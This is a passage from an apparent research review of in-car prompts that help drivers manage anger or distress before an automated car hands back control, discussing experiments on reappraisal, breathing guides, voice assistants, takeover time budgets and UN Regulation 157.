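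If the laboratory findings carried over to cars, reappraisal prompts would suit irritated drivers and distraction prompts would suit furious ones. But participants in the choice experiments could safely look away from an unpleasant picture. A furious driver in heavy traffic has little attention to spare, so distraction might be a bad choice on the road.

### Three prompts for a driver who has been cut off

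Suppose a driver is furious because another car cut in and forced them to brake hard. Any prompt would be unwelcome for the first few seconds, because the driver is busy restoring a safe gap. After that, the car could try one of three prompts.

A reappraisal prompt might be, "They may not have seen you. Perhaps they were about to miss their exit." The driver has to think about the event again, compare this explanation with their own ("he did that on purpose") and decide which is more believable. The prompt saves them from thinking up an alternative, but they may not accept the one it offers. A driver who saw the other driver laughing will probably reject it, and might keep arguing with it in their head for the next mile.

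A distraction prompt might be "What would you like to eat tonight?" To answer, the driver has to stop thinking about the other car, remember some options and choose one. This is easy to start because the question doesn't involve the event. The question need not be cheerful, since the analysis by Webb and colleagues found that neutral and pleasant distractions worked equally well. But the driver may picture the food or the contents of the fridge, which could interfere with watching the road.

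A breathing prompt might be: "Breathe in for four seconds, hold for one, breathe out for four, hold for one." Following it takes counting and some attention to the body, but no judgement about the other driver. The driver takes six breaths a minute. Susindar and Ferris (2023) used this rhythm in a driving simulator in *Evaluating Emotion Regulation Techniques for Supporting Driving Safety and Performance*. They had shortened the holds from the traditional four seconds, which many people find difficult. Their guide was visual, so drivers had one more thing to look at, which a spoken guide would avoid.

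Susindar and Ferris argue that spoken reappraisal prompts may compete with driving for mental resources. Their experiment did not test this claim because it did not include such a prompt. It compared the breathing guide with calming music, lavender scent and no help. Angry drivers rated their workload on a standard questionnaire scored out of 100. Their average rating was 73 with no help, 58 with the breathing guide, 46 with music and 48 with scent.

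These ratings suggest that being angry is hard work, so a prompt could save more effort than it requires. But only the music and scent groups differed significantly from the group with no help, and the reported statistics imply that the analysis included just 22 ratings, with five or six per group.

Drivers may also find overt techniques condescending, according to the plan for this experiment, Safe-D's *UTC Project Information Form TTI Student 09* (2021). The plan distinguishes overt techniques, such as asking a driver to reappraise, from covert ones, such as subtle cues that slow the breath.

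*Towards Mindless Stress Regulation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Béquet, Hidalgo-Muñoz and Jallais, 2020) reviews "mindless" techniques, meaning those that work without the driver's conscious attention. The researchers found 21 patents and 26 studies, but only six of the studies concerned driving. Most of the patents try to redirect attention with coloured light, music or smells. One would judge the driver's anxiety by how hard they shut the door, and release a scent if they slammed it. Béquet and colleagues prefer mindless techniques partly because meditation and breathing exercises could themselves mentally distract the driver.

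### What the 2024 review supports

Lohani, Do and Aisa (2024), in *Design considerations for future affective automotive interfaces*, reviewed research on how drivers manage their emotions. They found support for problem-solving, task-focused coping, mindfulness and relaxation. They also classed reappraisal and forgiveness as effective, but warned that reappraisal and distraction may be demanding to use while driving. They classed hostile confrontation, self-criticism, rumination and suppression as ineffective.

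Problem-solving means dealing with the cause of the trouble, and task-focused coping means concentrating on driving. After the car cuts in, a prompt such as "Ease off and leave a bigger gap" would combine the two. Following it keeps the driver's attention on the road, so it should add little to the demands of driving, and it makes a collision less likely even if the driver stays angry. Lohani and colleagues point out that drivers face so many different problems that a system to help with all of them would be hard to build.

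In the summary table of their review, Lohani and colleagues report better driving performance with relaxation, problem-solving, forgiveness and reappraisal, but only less anger and aggression with mindfulness. They adapted their method from Aldao and colleagues' *Emotion-regulation strategies across psychopathology* (2010), a meta-analysis of people's habitual strategies and their symptoms of mental disorders. They counted a strategy as effective if it maintained or improved performance, or if it reduced stress or negative emotion. A strategy could therefore qualify by making drivers feel better while their driving stayed the same.

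Much of the evidence also does not test prompts. For mindfulness, the table lists two correlational studies, of 122 and 309 people, and an experiment in which ten people received either mindfulness-based therapy or a standard therapy. A calm temperament or a course of therapy is very different from a one-sentence prompt from a car. Lohani and colleagues say that work on mindfulness in car interfaces is at an early stage, and in their table they list every promising strategy as still to be tested in an interface.

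Reappraisal has more experimental evidence in this table than mindfulness does, with three experiments of 36, 54 and 78 people. It also has a correlational study of 314 people. The warning about the demands of reappraisal comes from general psychology, and the review recommends testing this in driving. Distraction is not in the table. The main evidence for it is a study in which drivers who listened to music were less aggressive, but only when they were under little time pressure.

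How much these strategies demand of a driver probably depends on the road and the person. Lohani and colleagues expect reappraisal and distraction to cause more trouble in heavy traffic, which already takes up much of a driver's attention. They also note that a strategy takes less effort for people who use it habitually. A reappraisal prompt that is easy for one driver on an empty motorway could therefore be too much for another at a busy junction.

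### What changes when the car is driving

While a Level 3 car is driving itself, the driver can give a prompt their full attention, which should remove much of the case against reappraisal. A driver who has just read that a parent is in hospital could spend a few minutes considering what the message does and does not say, without having to steer or watch traffic. But this is an inference from how reappraisal's demands arise. The studies that Lohani and colleagues reviewed mostly concern people driving manually, and the choice experiments took place outside cars.

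Automation makes it easier for a driver to start a distraction strategy, such as a quiz, but a driver absorbed in it may find it hard to stop when the takeover request comes. In Kim and Jo's model for predicting slow takeovers, the driver's prior activity was the most important predictor. A more absorbing distraction may calm the driver better but leave them less ready to drive.

Distraction also leaves the meaning of an event unchanged, so the emotion may come back. A driver whose parent is in hospital could start worrying again once they put the quiz away, just as they take the wheel. A successful reappraisal would be more likely to last into the manual drive, but reappraisal is most likely to fail when the news is very bad. A car might do better to offer a distraction first and a reappraisal once the distress has eased, though Petter and colleagues leave combinations of strategies out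 of their model.

Distraction can direct a driver's attention to the road. Gross's definition includes focusing on unemotional parts of the present situation, which for a driver upset by a message include the traffic. As the exit approaches, the car could say, "A lorry is joining ahead. Which lane will you need?" This might take the driver's mind off the message while helping them rebuild their awareness of the road. It would probably work less well for a driver who is angry at the lorry. The idea follows from the definition, but none of the works discussed here tests it.

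Other claims about regulating emotions before a takeover also go beyond the evidence. *Affective Automotive User Interfaces* suggests that regulation could restore drivers' awareness before a takeover request, for instance when a game or conversation has left them emotional. It bases this on experiments in which angry or sad people were worse at locating things on the road, but those experiments didn't involve takeovers. Béquet and colleagues similarly reason that stress from activities during automated driving could affect the takeover, but they don't cite a test of this.

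*Detecting sources of anger in automated driving* studied people in an automated car and found that angry participants did not scan a narrower area than the others. This conflicts with the result for angry taxi drivers, who scanned less widely. The researchers suggest that the taxi drivers may have trusted the automation more and so monitored the road less. Calming a driver may therefore not always widen their attention.

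In the same study, some participants seemed to pass a threshold after which each new irritation kept them angry, so the researchers recommend mindfulness exercises or a calming cabin before drivers reach that point. Acting early would suit reappraisal, which works best on mild emotion. But the software would have to recognise mild irritation, and it would interrupt many drivers who would have calmed down anyway.

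## What have emotion-regulation prompts in cars achieved?

Some prompts have made angry or frustrated people feel and drive better in simulators. Others have had no clear effect, and one made drivers weave more in their lane. Most of the experiments involve manual driving. Zhao and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing the 2020 proposal. Their participants took over from automation faster and more steadily when an assistant's tone matched their mood. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a car detects a driver's emotion, responds with a prompt and then hands over control.

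### Voices that match the driver's mood

A cheerful voice may be wrong for an unhappy driver. In *Matching In-Car Voice with Driver State* (2005), Jonsson, Nass and colleagues showed 40 adults a few minutes of film clips, happy ones for half of them and sad or disturbing ones for the rest. Each person then drove a course in a PlayStation 2 game while a recorded passenger called Chris made 36 remarks, such as asking whether the lanes were a little too narrow. Everyone heard the same words, but half of each group heard them in an energetic voice and the other half in a subdued one.

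Drivers whose mood matched the voice had less than half as many accidents as the others. They also talked to Chris more and felt more alert. The matching voice for upset drivers was the subdued one, so a bright tone meant to cheer them up could have done harm. Jonsson and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to attend to a voice whose emotion matches their own.

The difference in accidents is large, but the evidence for it is weak. Each combination of mood and voice had only about ten drivers, and the result is right at the usual threshold for significance (p = .05). As a test of attention, drivers also had to honk whenever they heard a horn, and their response times did not differ significantly. Every driver heard a voice, so the experiment cannot show whether the matching voice prevented accidents or the mismatched one caused them.

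Zhao and colleagues extended the idea to takeovers. They put 40 people in a happy or sad mood and gave them an assistant whose tone either matched that mood or did not. Takeovers were faster and steadier when the tone matched. Most experiments on mood alone found no difference in takeover time, so the way a car speaks to its driver may affect the takeover even if the driver's mood by itself does not.

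The researchers had induced the moods, so they knew which tone would match, but a real car would have to infer the driver's mood from sensor data. A car that mistook sadness for happiness would choose the wrong tone and might do worse than one that always sounded neutral. Suppose that, compared with a neutral voice, a matching tone makes takeovers 0.1 seconds faster and a mismatched one makes them 0.3 seconds slower. The car would then have to choose correctly more than 75 per cent of the time to make takeovers faster on average, because at 75 per cent the gains and losses cancel out (0.1 × 0.75 = 0.3 × 0.25). Several detectors that researchers have tested on new drivers fall short of that.

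Matching a driver's emotion is also different from helping the driver manage a negative one, which is what Du and colleagues proposed. An assistant that uses a subdued voice with a sad driver may not make the driver less sad, and may work because it is easier to listen to. The reason might not matter to a carmaker, but the result is only indirect evidence for regulating emotion.

Zhao and colleagues did not test anger, the emotion with the clearest effect on driving. Jonsson and colleagues did not really test it either, since their questionnaire measured upset with 12 words that included "scared", "sad" and "guilt" but not "angry". It is hard to say what tone would match a furious driver, because a voice that also sounded furious might make things worse and a very calm one would be a mismatch.

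Béquet and colleagues describe an "empathic GPS" whose voice became calmer when the driver's skin conductance indicated stress. Drivers found this voice more pleasant but were no less stressed. The GPS's designers meant the voice to counter the driver's state, whereas Jonsson and colleagues recommend one that matches it.

Jonsson and colleagues warn that if the car's voice followed every change in the driver's emotion, it would add to mental load and seem unstable. They recommend that the voice respond to longer-lasting moods as well as brief emotions. This would also help when a detector's estimates fluctuate from second to second.

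### Prompts that reinterpret events on the road

The best direct evidence for reappraisal prompts comes from *Emotion regulation for frustrating driving contexts* (Harris and Nass, 2011). In this study, 36 people drove a difficult simulated course with long red lights and drivers who cut in. After each frustrating event, one group heard a prompt that played it down, another heard a prompt that pointed out what other drivers or pedestrians had done wrong, and the rest heard nothing.

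Drivers who heard prompts that played down events drove better and reported less negative emotion than either of the other groups. Because one of those groups drove in silence, the result shows a benefit over having no prompt, which the experiment on matching voices could not show. It also suggests that the mental effort of reappraisal need not outweigh its benefits, even during manual driving.

The true benefit is probably smaller than the measured one. If the groups were equal, each had 12 people, and a difference between them would be statistically significant only if it were at least about 0.8 standard deviations. In laboratory experiments, reappraising an event has an average effect of 0.36 standard deviations, less than half as large. An experiment would need about 120 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size.

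A larger experiment had less encouraging results. *Emotion regulation for drivers*, Harris's doctoral dissertation, compared reappraisal with suppression in 112 people and found differences in their attitudes but hardly any in their driving.

Krüger, Bosch and colleagues (2021), in *In-Vehicle Frustration Mitigation via Voice-User Interfaces*, tested a voice assistant that adapted its help to each frustrating traffic situation. Participants with the assistant tended to be less frustrated than those without it. But only 13 people took part, about half of them with the assistant, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

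A prompt's wording can determine whether it helps. Jonsson and colleagues mention an earlier experiment of theirs in which a car commented on people's bad driving. The comments had a clear positive effect only when they blamed the driving environment rather than the driver. A prompt such as "You are getting angry" might fail because it also sounds like criticism.

Harris and Nass planned the events that their prompts followed, so they did not need to detect drivers' emotions. A production car could respond in a similar way when its sensors detect another vehicle cutting in. It would not have to read the driver's face, but it would sometimes console a driver who didn't mind, and it would not help with incidental emotion, such as distress over a message.

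### Assistants that talk to angry drivers

Spoken help can apparently both reduce anger and improve driving. In *The effects of social interactions with in-vehicle agents*, Jeon, Walker and Gable (2015) put 60 students in an angry or neutral mood and had them drive a simulator with one of two kinds of speaking software agent. Both agents improved driving and awareness of the surroundings, and lowered anger and perceived workload.

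In the researchers' statistical model, anger affected driving by reducing drivers' awareness of their surroundings. If that is right, an agent could help angry drivers by telling them about the traffic, even if it didn't calm them.

Simple instructions may also help. Susindar and Ferris cite an earlier experiment by Jeon's group in which prompts such as "take a deep breath" and "relax your grip on the wheel" reduced anxiety in anxious drivers.

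The broadest comparison of different kinds of help, *Improving Driver Emotions with Affective Strategies* (Braun, Schubert and colleagues, 2019), had less impressive results. The participants were 60 BMW employees, half of them angry and half sad. Each person wrote about an upsetting event from their own life, then drove a simulated motorway five times. They spent five minutes at the start of each drive retelling the story aloud to themselves.

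On one drive the car offered no help. On the others, it responded with one of the following:

- Coloured light along the dashboard, purple-blue for anger or green-yellow for sadness.
- An angry or sad cartoon face that filled the central screen.
- A voice assistant that announced it had detected distraction and offered to turn on the radio.
- An empathic assistant that asked whether the driver was all right, said it sometimes felt the same way, and offered music.

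None of these improved driving. The light made it worse, with drivers' position in the lane varying more than it did with no help. Among angry drivers, the standard deviation of lane position reached 23 cm, close to the 25 cm that researchers treat as the threshold for unsafe driving. The eye tracker did not show drivers looking around more, so it is unclear how the light interfered.

People's anger and sadness faded during the drives even when the car did nothing, presumably because they had stopped retelling the story. The emotions faded most with the empathic assistant and least with the cartoon face. Braun and colleagues conclude in their summary that the empathic assistant improved negative states best, but they report in their results that these tendencies were not statistically significant. Participants also knew that the study compared ways of responding to emotion, which may have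 influenced their ratings.

The empathic assistant was the most pleasant to use, but it also gave drivers the most to listen to. Braun and colleagues suggest that this extra load may have cancelled out any benefit to driving from the reduction in negative emotion. Alternatively, the anger and sadness may have impaired driving only slightly, leaving little to improve. The experiment could not measure this impairment because it had no group in a neutral mood.

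### Free conversation with a language model

Unlike a recorded prompt, a conversational assistant can respond when a driver argues with it or asks it to explain itself. *ChatGPT on the Road* (Bond, Choe and colleagues, 2025) tested CARA, an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, now an old model. Forty people each drove a moving simulator manually for about 15 minutes with CARA, 15 with a scripted agent and 15 with no agent. Each drive included four stressful events, such as a child running into the road or a driver behind honking aggressively.

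After each event, a human operator played the same prewritten expression of sympathy with both CARA and the scripted agent. Only drivers with CARA could start a conversation at any time, by saying "Hey, CARA", and talk about whatever they liked.

Driving was steadiest with CARA. Forward acceleration varied 15 per cent less than with no agent, sideways acceleration 22 per cent less and lane position 16 per cent less. All three also varied significantly less with CARA than with the scripted agent. Lane position varied as much with the scripted agent as with none, so the expressions of sympathy apparently did little by themselves.

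CARA did not achieve this by relieving negative emotion. Average scores for negative feelings were 19.6 both with CARA and with no agent, and 19.7 with the scripted agent. Positive feelings were somewhat higher with CARA, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. They had not tried to upset anyone beforehand, so participants may have had little distress to relieve.

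The conversation may simply have kept people alert. Bond and colleagues cite research in which a verbal task improved lane keeping late in a long, tiring drive. If so, talking could help a bored driver prepare for a takeover but might do nothing for one who is already tense.

Steadier driving is also not always safer. A driver who is absorbed in conversation and brakes late or barely brakes for the child could have less variable acceleration than one who brakes hard. The researchers measured speed, acceleration, jerk, steering and lane position, none of which shows how close anyone came to hitting something.

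### Breathing guides, music and scent

Susindar and Ferris tested a breathing guide, music and scent, which need no conversation. They divided 46 people into four groups, one of which had no help. They angered participants with red light and an intermittent high-pitched noise, which they blamed on a machining laboratory upstairs. To make the same people happy, they let them spin a wheel of fortune for $5 and told them that the odds of winning were one in eight, although the wheel always landed on "winner".

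Participants then came to 30 or 31 yellow lights in a row. The researchers scored risk-taking as the share of lights that participants drove through on yellow, leaving out any light where they got a ticket for running a red. The researchers also measured the gap to the car in front in seconds and counted two seconds or less as tailgating.

| Help | Yellow-light score when angry | Yellow-light score when happy | Gap when angry (s) | Gap when happy (s) |
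|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.47 | 3.81 | 4.03 |
| Breathing guide | 0.46 | 0.38 | 3.63 | 5.36 |
| Calming music | 0.47 | 0.36 | 2.15 | 6.58 |
| Lavender scent | 0.43 | 0.52 | 7.32 | 4.99 |

Angry drivers scored significantly lower for risk with the breathing guide or the lavender scent than with no help. But the scent did not make happy drivers more cautious, and they took significantly more risks with it than with the breathing guide or music. Susindar and Ferris suggest that the scent may have made them happier instead of calming them. If so, a car that mistook excitement for anger could release the scent and make the driver more reckless.

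Music lowered the average risk score of angry drivers, but they also followed the car in front most closely with music, which the yellow-light results alone would not show. Their average gap was significantly shorter than with the scent, but not significantly shorter than with no help.

The yellow-light score has a serious flaw, because running red lights can lower it and make worse driving look less risky. Suppose a driver meets 30 lights, stops at 15 and passes the other 15 on yellow, for a score of 15/30, or 0.50. If the driver runs five of those 15 lights on red instead, the score falls to 10/25, or 0.40. The reported statistics also imply only about six or seven scores per group.

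Other studies also suggest that how people feel is a poor guide to how well they drive. Béquet and colleagues review a butterfly worn on the wrist that moves its wings according to the driver's stress, measured by skin conductance. Drivers felt more stressed when it was on, but they drove better. Its designers thought that people needed more practice with it. Another system, which added white noise to music depending on the driver's breathing, lowered both self-reported and physiological arousal.

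A Virginia Tech thesis, *Understanding and Regulating Happy and Sad Emotional States in Driving Through Music*, found that happy music made sad drivers happier. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that upset drivers had more accidents when they heard an energetic voice, because a driver could feel happier without driving more safely. In the same thesis, the happy drivers among the 42 participants kept less distance from the car ahead.

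### Systems that detect an emotion and respond

In most of these experiments, a researcher decided when to help. *An Edge-Computing-Based Emotion-Aware Adaptive Lighting System for Intelligent Cockpits* (2026) describes a prototype in which software made that decision based on the driver's face. Twelve people sat in a stationary car and watched a traffic video in which another vehicle cut in and honked. When the software classified a face as angry with high enough confidence, the cabin lights changed colour and pulsed once every ten seconds to encourage slow breathing.

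With the lights, the software's anger reading returned to a safe level in 9.8 seconds on average, compared with 17.1 seconds without them. The result may be weak evidence of how people felt because, as the researchers acknowledge, the same software both triggered the lights and measured their effect. Coloured light also changes the facial image that the software analyses. The video paused once the lighting came on, which could have calmed people unless it also paused at that point in the comparison without lights.

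Even if the effect is real, the readings recovered only about seven seconds later without special lighting. An angry expression can vanish that quickly while the driver remains angry, so the lights may have changed only the expression.

In *Enhancing Driver Experience in SAE Level 3 Automated Vehicles*, Zeng, Alam and Bazilinskyy (2025) came closest to combining emotion detection with a prompt in a Level 3 car. They built a small dashboard robot with a camera and software that assigned the driver's expression to one of seven categories. If the robot detected anger, for example, it said that traffic could be tough, assured the driver that the system could handle it, and offered calming music.

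Twelve people watched a five-minute video of automated driving twice, once with these emotional responses and once with only the robot's comments on the traffic. Half of them played a game on a tablet throughout. The emotional responses did not make the robot seem more useful or more satisfying. With them, average workload rose from 22 to 31 on a scale of 0 to 100 among the people who weren't playing, and stayed at 47 among those who were. Both groups also felt more rushed, by 18 points on the same scale.

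The robot was often wrong about the emotion, and nine of the 12 participants questioned its accuracy. Its reassurance about the traffic also confused two people, one of whom said, "I'm not sure if I should take over control." In a real Level 3 car, a driver confused in this way might take the wheel unnecessarily, and one who got used to the robot talking might ignore a real takeover request.

The study included no takeover requests, so it cannot show whether the robot helped or harmed takeovers. An experiment on the whole proposal would need drivers whom the software had never recorded, and would have to compare prompts with silence before a takeover. It should also include a group that hears neutral conversation, because an improvement that came from keeping drivers alert could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of calming them.

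### What drivers are willing to accept

Drivers like some kinds of help much more than others, and they particularly dislike seeing their emotion on a screen. In the study by Braun and colleagues, 26 of the 60 participants found the cartoon face disturbing or stressful, and 17 saw no use for it. In *Exploring Empathy for Emotion-Aware Vehicles* (Berens, Kitting and colleagues, 2026), 18 people tried five kinds of response in a simulator and rated animated emojis lowest. Some participants thought the emojis showed the car's own reaction.

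The same participants rated music highest for its influence on their own emotions, at 1.44 on a scale from −2 to 2. They heard fast music in a sad scenario and slow music when they were short of time or facing an aggressive driver. Berens and colleagues did not measure driving, so these ratings show what people could imagine affecting them. Everyone also received the responses in the same order, with emojis first and the voice assistant last.

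Opinions on spoken help are more divided. Nineteen of Braun and colleagues' participants preferred the empathic assistant to the plain one, nine preferred the plain one, and 17 noticed no difference. Twelve disliked the empathic assistant, and nine found it distracting. Some complained that it was paternalistic, although the researchers concluded that most people did not find its suggestions too patronising.

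Language models may make spoken help more acceptable. Bond and colleagues recorded the first choices of 39 people. Of these, 25 chose CARA, the language-model agent, two chose the scripted agent, and 12, nearly a third, preferred to drive without an agent.

How drivers react to a prompt also depends on what they are doing. Four of the people who tried Zeng and colleagues' robot found it annoying, and several said this was because it interrupted their work. One said that open questions wasted time and that specific suggestions would have been better. A Level 3 driver who is answering emails may therefore resent a prompt that a bored driver would welcome.

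A calming prompt should also be hard to mistake for a warning. Berens and colleagues suggest that people may have misunderstood a soothing seat vibration because driver-assistance systems often use vibration as an alert. Giving takeover requests a different sound, voice and position would reduce this risk, and the car could stop all calming prompts before issuing a request.

Of the 23 people Berens and colleagues interviewed, nine raised concerns about what data the car would store and how that data would be used, and six feared misuse or being watched. Five said that drivers must be able to turn the system off completely, and four wanted a physical way to disconnect it.

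Acceptance could also change with use. When participants rated the system of Berens and colleagues as a whole, they gave novelty the highest score, 2.06 on a scale from −3 to 3. Most of the experiments lasted no more than a couple of hours, but an owner might hear the same sympathetic message in traffic jams for years.

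## How long can a car delay a handover?

A Level 3 car can delay a handover for minutes if the reason is a motorway exit, but hardly at all for an obstacle or a fault. Experimenters mostly recommend giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds to take over, which is too short for most calming techniques. UN rules let a car give more notice of a planned handover, but require it to request a takeover as soon as it detects an unexpected problem. They also let the driver take control at almost any time.

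### Three kinds of delay

Du and colleagues suggested that a car could "delay or avoid" handing over control, which could mean three things. The car could give earlier notice, so that the driver has longer to prepare but the automation still ends at the same place. It could postpone the handover by driving on for as long as conditions allow, perhaps to the next exit. Or it could keep control altogether.

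When a car must hand over control by a fixed point, waiting longer to alert the driver gives the driver less notice. If the car is three minutes from an exit and waits two minutes for the driver to calm down, it can give at most one minute's notice.

The possible kinds of delay depend on the reason for the handover. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that drive themselves at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. It defines a planned event as one known in advance, such as a motorway exit. Unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry.

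| Reason for the handover | Earlier notice | Postponement | No handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway exit | Possible, by minutes | Possible if the automation also works beyond the exit | Possible if the car stops or stays on suitable roads |
| Roadworks or bad weather | Depends on how early the car detects the problem | Not allowed after detection | The car stops if the driver doesn't respond |
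| Obstacle a few seconds away | Not possible | Not possible | The car brakes or swerves by itself if a collision is imminent |
| Serious fault | Not possible | Not allowed | The car may start to stop immediately |

With better information, a car can plan for some handovers that would otherwise be sudden. If a traffic service reports roadworks 10 km ahead, the car can prepare the driver much as it would for an exit, but it can't do this for a load that has just fallen off a lorry.

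### How much time drivers need

The time budget has to cover the takeover time and leave the driver time to deal with whatever lies ahead. This remaining time is the takeover buffer. A driver who takes control two seconds into a seven-second budget has a five-second buffer.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, studied this buffer with 57 people aged 18 to 72 in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The car drove itself at 100 km/h and requested a takeover seven seconds before it would reach a crash in its lane. Each person took over nine times, in three traffic densities and during three versions of a memory task. In the hardest version, they had to press a button whenever a blue box appeared in the same position as two steps earlier.

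Every driver avoided the crash. Drivers with buffers of five to six seconds were the most satisfied with their takeovers and felt the least at risk. Drivers with longer buffers also braked more gently and had a longer minimum time to collision. Heavier traffic made every measure worse, even though the time budget stayed the same.

The researchers divided the buffer into a "safety buffer", the time drivers spent on the manoeuvre, and a "comfort buffer", any time left afterwards. If a driver with a seven-second budget takes control at two seconds and finishes changing lanes at five, the safety buffer is three seconds and the comfort buffer is two. Drivers who finished within a second of taking control tended to do badly, probably because they rushed or overreacted. The comfort buffer significantly affected only how hard people braked, not their satisfaction or sense of risk.

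The experiment provides weaker evidence for a five- to six-second buffer than it may seem. Every request came seven seconds before the crash site, so the buffer depended on how quickly the driver took over and was not set by the researchers. A driver who took over in two seconds, for example, had a five-second buffer. Quicker drivers may have been more skilled or had an emptier road, and might have driven better with any buffer. The experiment also cannot show whether a ten-second buffer would have been better or worse, because no buffer could exceed seven seconds.

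Drivers themselves generally wanted more than seven seconds. For groups of drivers with similar takeover times, Liang and colleagues fitted the preferred time budget, in seconds, as

preferred budget = 0.86 × median takeover time + 6.14.

This gives about 7.9 seconds for a group that takes over in two seconds and 10.4 seconds for one that takes five. The researchers turned these preferences into a simpler rule, in which the car predicts the driver's takeover time and adds 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less, or 5.30 seconds if it is longer. At 100 km/h, the car would issue its request 232 metres ahead for a driver predicted to take two seconds and 286 metres ahead for one predicted to take five.

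Under the rule, a driver whose predicted takeover time is 3.0 seconds gets a budget of 9.35 seconds, while one predicted to take 3.1 seconds gets only 8.4. A small prediction error could therefore give a slow driver almost a second less to take over.

The rule's budgets were closer to what drivers said they wanted than a fixed seven seconds was, with an average error 13 per cent smaller. But the researchers apparently tested the rule on the same answers they had used to choose the buffers. A fixed budget of nine seconds might also have done better than seven, because most people wanted more time. No one in the experiment drove with a budget that adapted to them.

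### What other timing studies recommend

The same researchers reviewed 100 articles on takeovers in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026). They list 11 experiments whose recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. Subtracting typical takeover times from the recommendations in ten of these experiments gives an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, which seems to agree with the Delft experiment.

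This average partly reflects which budgets the experimenters chose to test. In eight of the 11 experiments, the recommended budget was the longest one tested, or longer. Several experiments compared only two budgets, such as four and seven seconds, and the longer one was recommended. One experiment, with a recommended budget of 15 seconds, raises the average buffer from about 5.3 to 6.0 seconds.

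Average takeover times also vary too much for one fixed time budget to suit everyone. A meta-analysis described in the review found that study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some responses are much slower than average, so a budget based on the average driver would leave some people far too little time. The 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers averaged only about 1.1 seconds, but those drivers may have been watching the road.

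Liang and colleagues expect outcomes to improve as drivers get more notice, up to a point, and then slowly decline. They sketched this curve from earlier findings and have not fitted it to data. They cite research suggesting that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. The best length of notice may also depend on the driver and the aim. In one study they cite, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. In another, researchers tested up to a minute and considered ten seconds acceptable.

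A two-stage warning, which first tells the driver to get ready and then asks them to take over, could give more notice without an early alarm. Liang and colleagues describe an experiment in which drivers preferred a gap of seven seconds between the two stages. When the gap was nine seconds, they paid more attention to what they had been doing before. An upset driver might return to a message on their phone.

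### Requests that adapt to the driver

Researchers have proposed adapting the time budget to several features of the driver and the road, but none of the timing experiments described here used emotion to set it.

Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, tested time budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds in simulated rural and urban settings while people typed text or searched for items on a tablet. In a separate experiment, they compared warnings in the driver's line of sight with warnings on a lower display. They measured mental workload with a questionnaire, eye tracking and recordings of brain activity. They recommend longer budgets for harmless takeovers in complex surroundings and shorter ones for hazards in simple surroundings.

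Workload is different from emotion. A difficult puzzle can take up a driver's attention without upsetting them, and a sad driver may be doing nothing. So a system that adapts to workload might give a distressed driver who is staring out of the window only a short time to take over.

Other adaptive designs have dealt with distraction and fatigue. Li and colleagues (2021) offered tired drivers buffers of three, four, five or six seconds. In the 2025 paper, Liang and colleagues report that drivers preferred four seconds. In the later review, Liang and colleagues describe four seconds as the minimum that kept collisions below a preset rate. Only the review gives a safety reason for choosing four seconds.

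The Delft researchers asked participants whether they tended to take over in an angry or anxious style, but their rule for setting the budget does not use the answers. In their review, they warn that high arousal can lead to overreaction under stress. Their table of possible inputs for predicting takeover time covers the road, the automation, the driver's background, movements and gaze, and signs of cognitive state such as heart rate, but it does not include emotion.

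Leaving emotion out of the prediction may be reasonable, because mood seems to affect how people drive after a takeover more than how quickly they take over. If a car did adapt to anger, lengthening the buffer would therefore make more sense than predicting a slower response. No one knows how much longer the buffer should be, and an angry driver might use the extra seconds to accelerate.

### What Regulation 157 requires

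Under Regulation 157, the car must issue its takeover request, or "transition demand", early enough for a safe transition. For a planned event, this means early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, or a fault that prevents the car from meeting the rules, the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem.

The car keeps driving during the demand. It may slow down, but it must not normally stop. It must make the demand more insistent within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car waits at least ten seconds from the start of the demand before it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. If there is a severe fault, it may begin the manoeuvre at once.

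After issuing a transition demand, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds for the driver to take over, and it can wait longer if there is enough road. A very long demand would be unpleasant because the driver would hear an escalating alarm throughout. For an upset driver, it would probably be better to announce the exit quietly a minute or two ahead and issue the formal demand later. The rules on transition demands do not appear to prevent this.

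The rules also limit how late a car can issue a demand before an exit. At 100 km/h, a car travels 278 metres in ten seconds. The minimal risk manoeuvre should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s², which takes another 96 metres (27.8² ÷ 8). The demand must therefore begin at least 374 metres before the exit if the car keeps its speed until it brakes. Braking at 2 m/s² increases the distance to about 470 metres.

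Before it issues the demand, the car has to decide whether to postpone it. Once a demand has started, it can end only when the driver takes over or the minimal risk manoeuvre begins, so the car can't cancel it if the driver looks distressed. The car must also suspend any non-driving activities on its built-in displays. This would probably cut off a quiz or breathing exercise on the car's screen, but not a video on the driver's own phone.

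### Drivers who are unavailable or who take control early

Regulation 157 requires the car to check that the driver is in the seat, wearing a seat belt and available to take over. To count the driver as available, the car must have detected at least two separate signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, deliberate head or body movements, or use of the driving controls. A driver in tears would probably pass, because they would still be blinking and moving.

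The system may classify the driver as unavailable at any time, so a carmaker could perhaps treat extreme distress as unavailability. But this would do nearly the opposite of what Du and colleagues suggested. The car would have to warn the driver immediately and, if the warning went on for 15 seconds, issue a transition demand. If the driver still did not respond, the car could begin stopping ten seconds after the demand. From 100 km/h, it could be stationary about 32 seconds after the first warning.

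The minimal risk manoeuvre ends with the car stopped and its hazard lights on. A car that can change lanes by itself may be able to reach the hard shoulder, but others stop in their own lane. The driver must restart the car before using the automation again. The manoeuvre is meant for drivers who fail to respond, and it would be a drastic way to give someone time to calm down.

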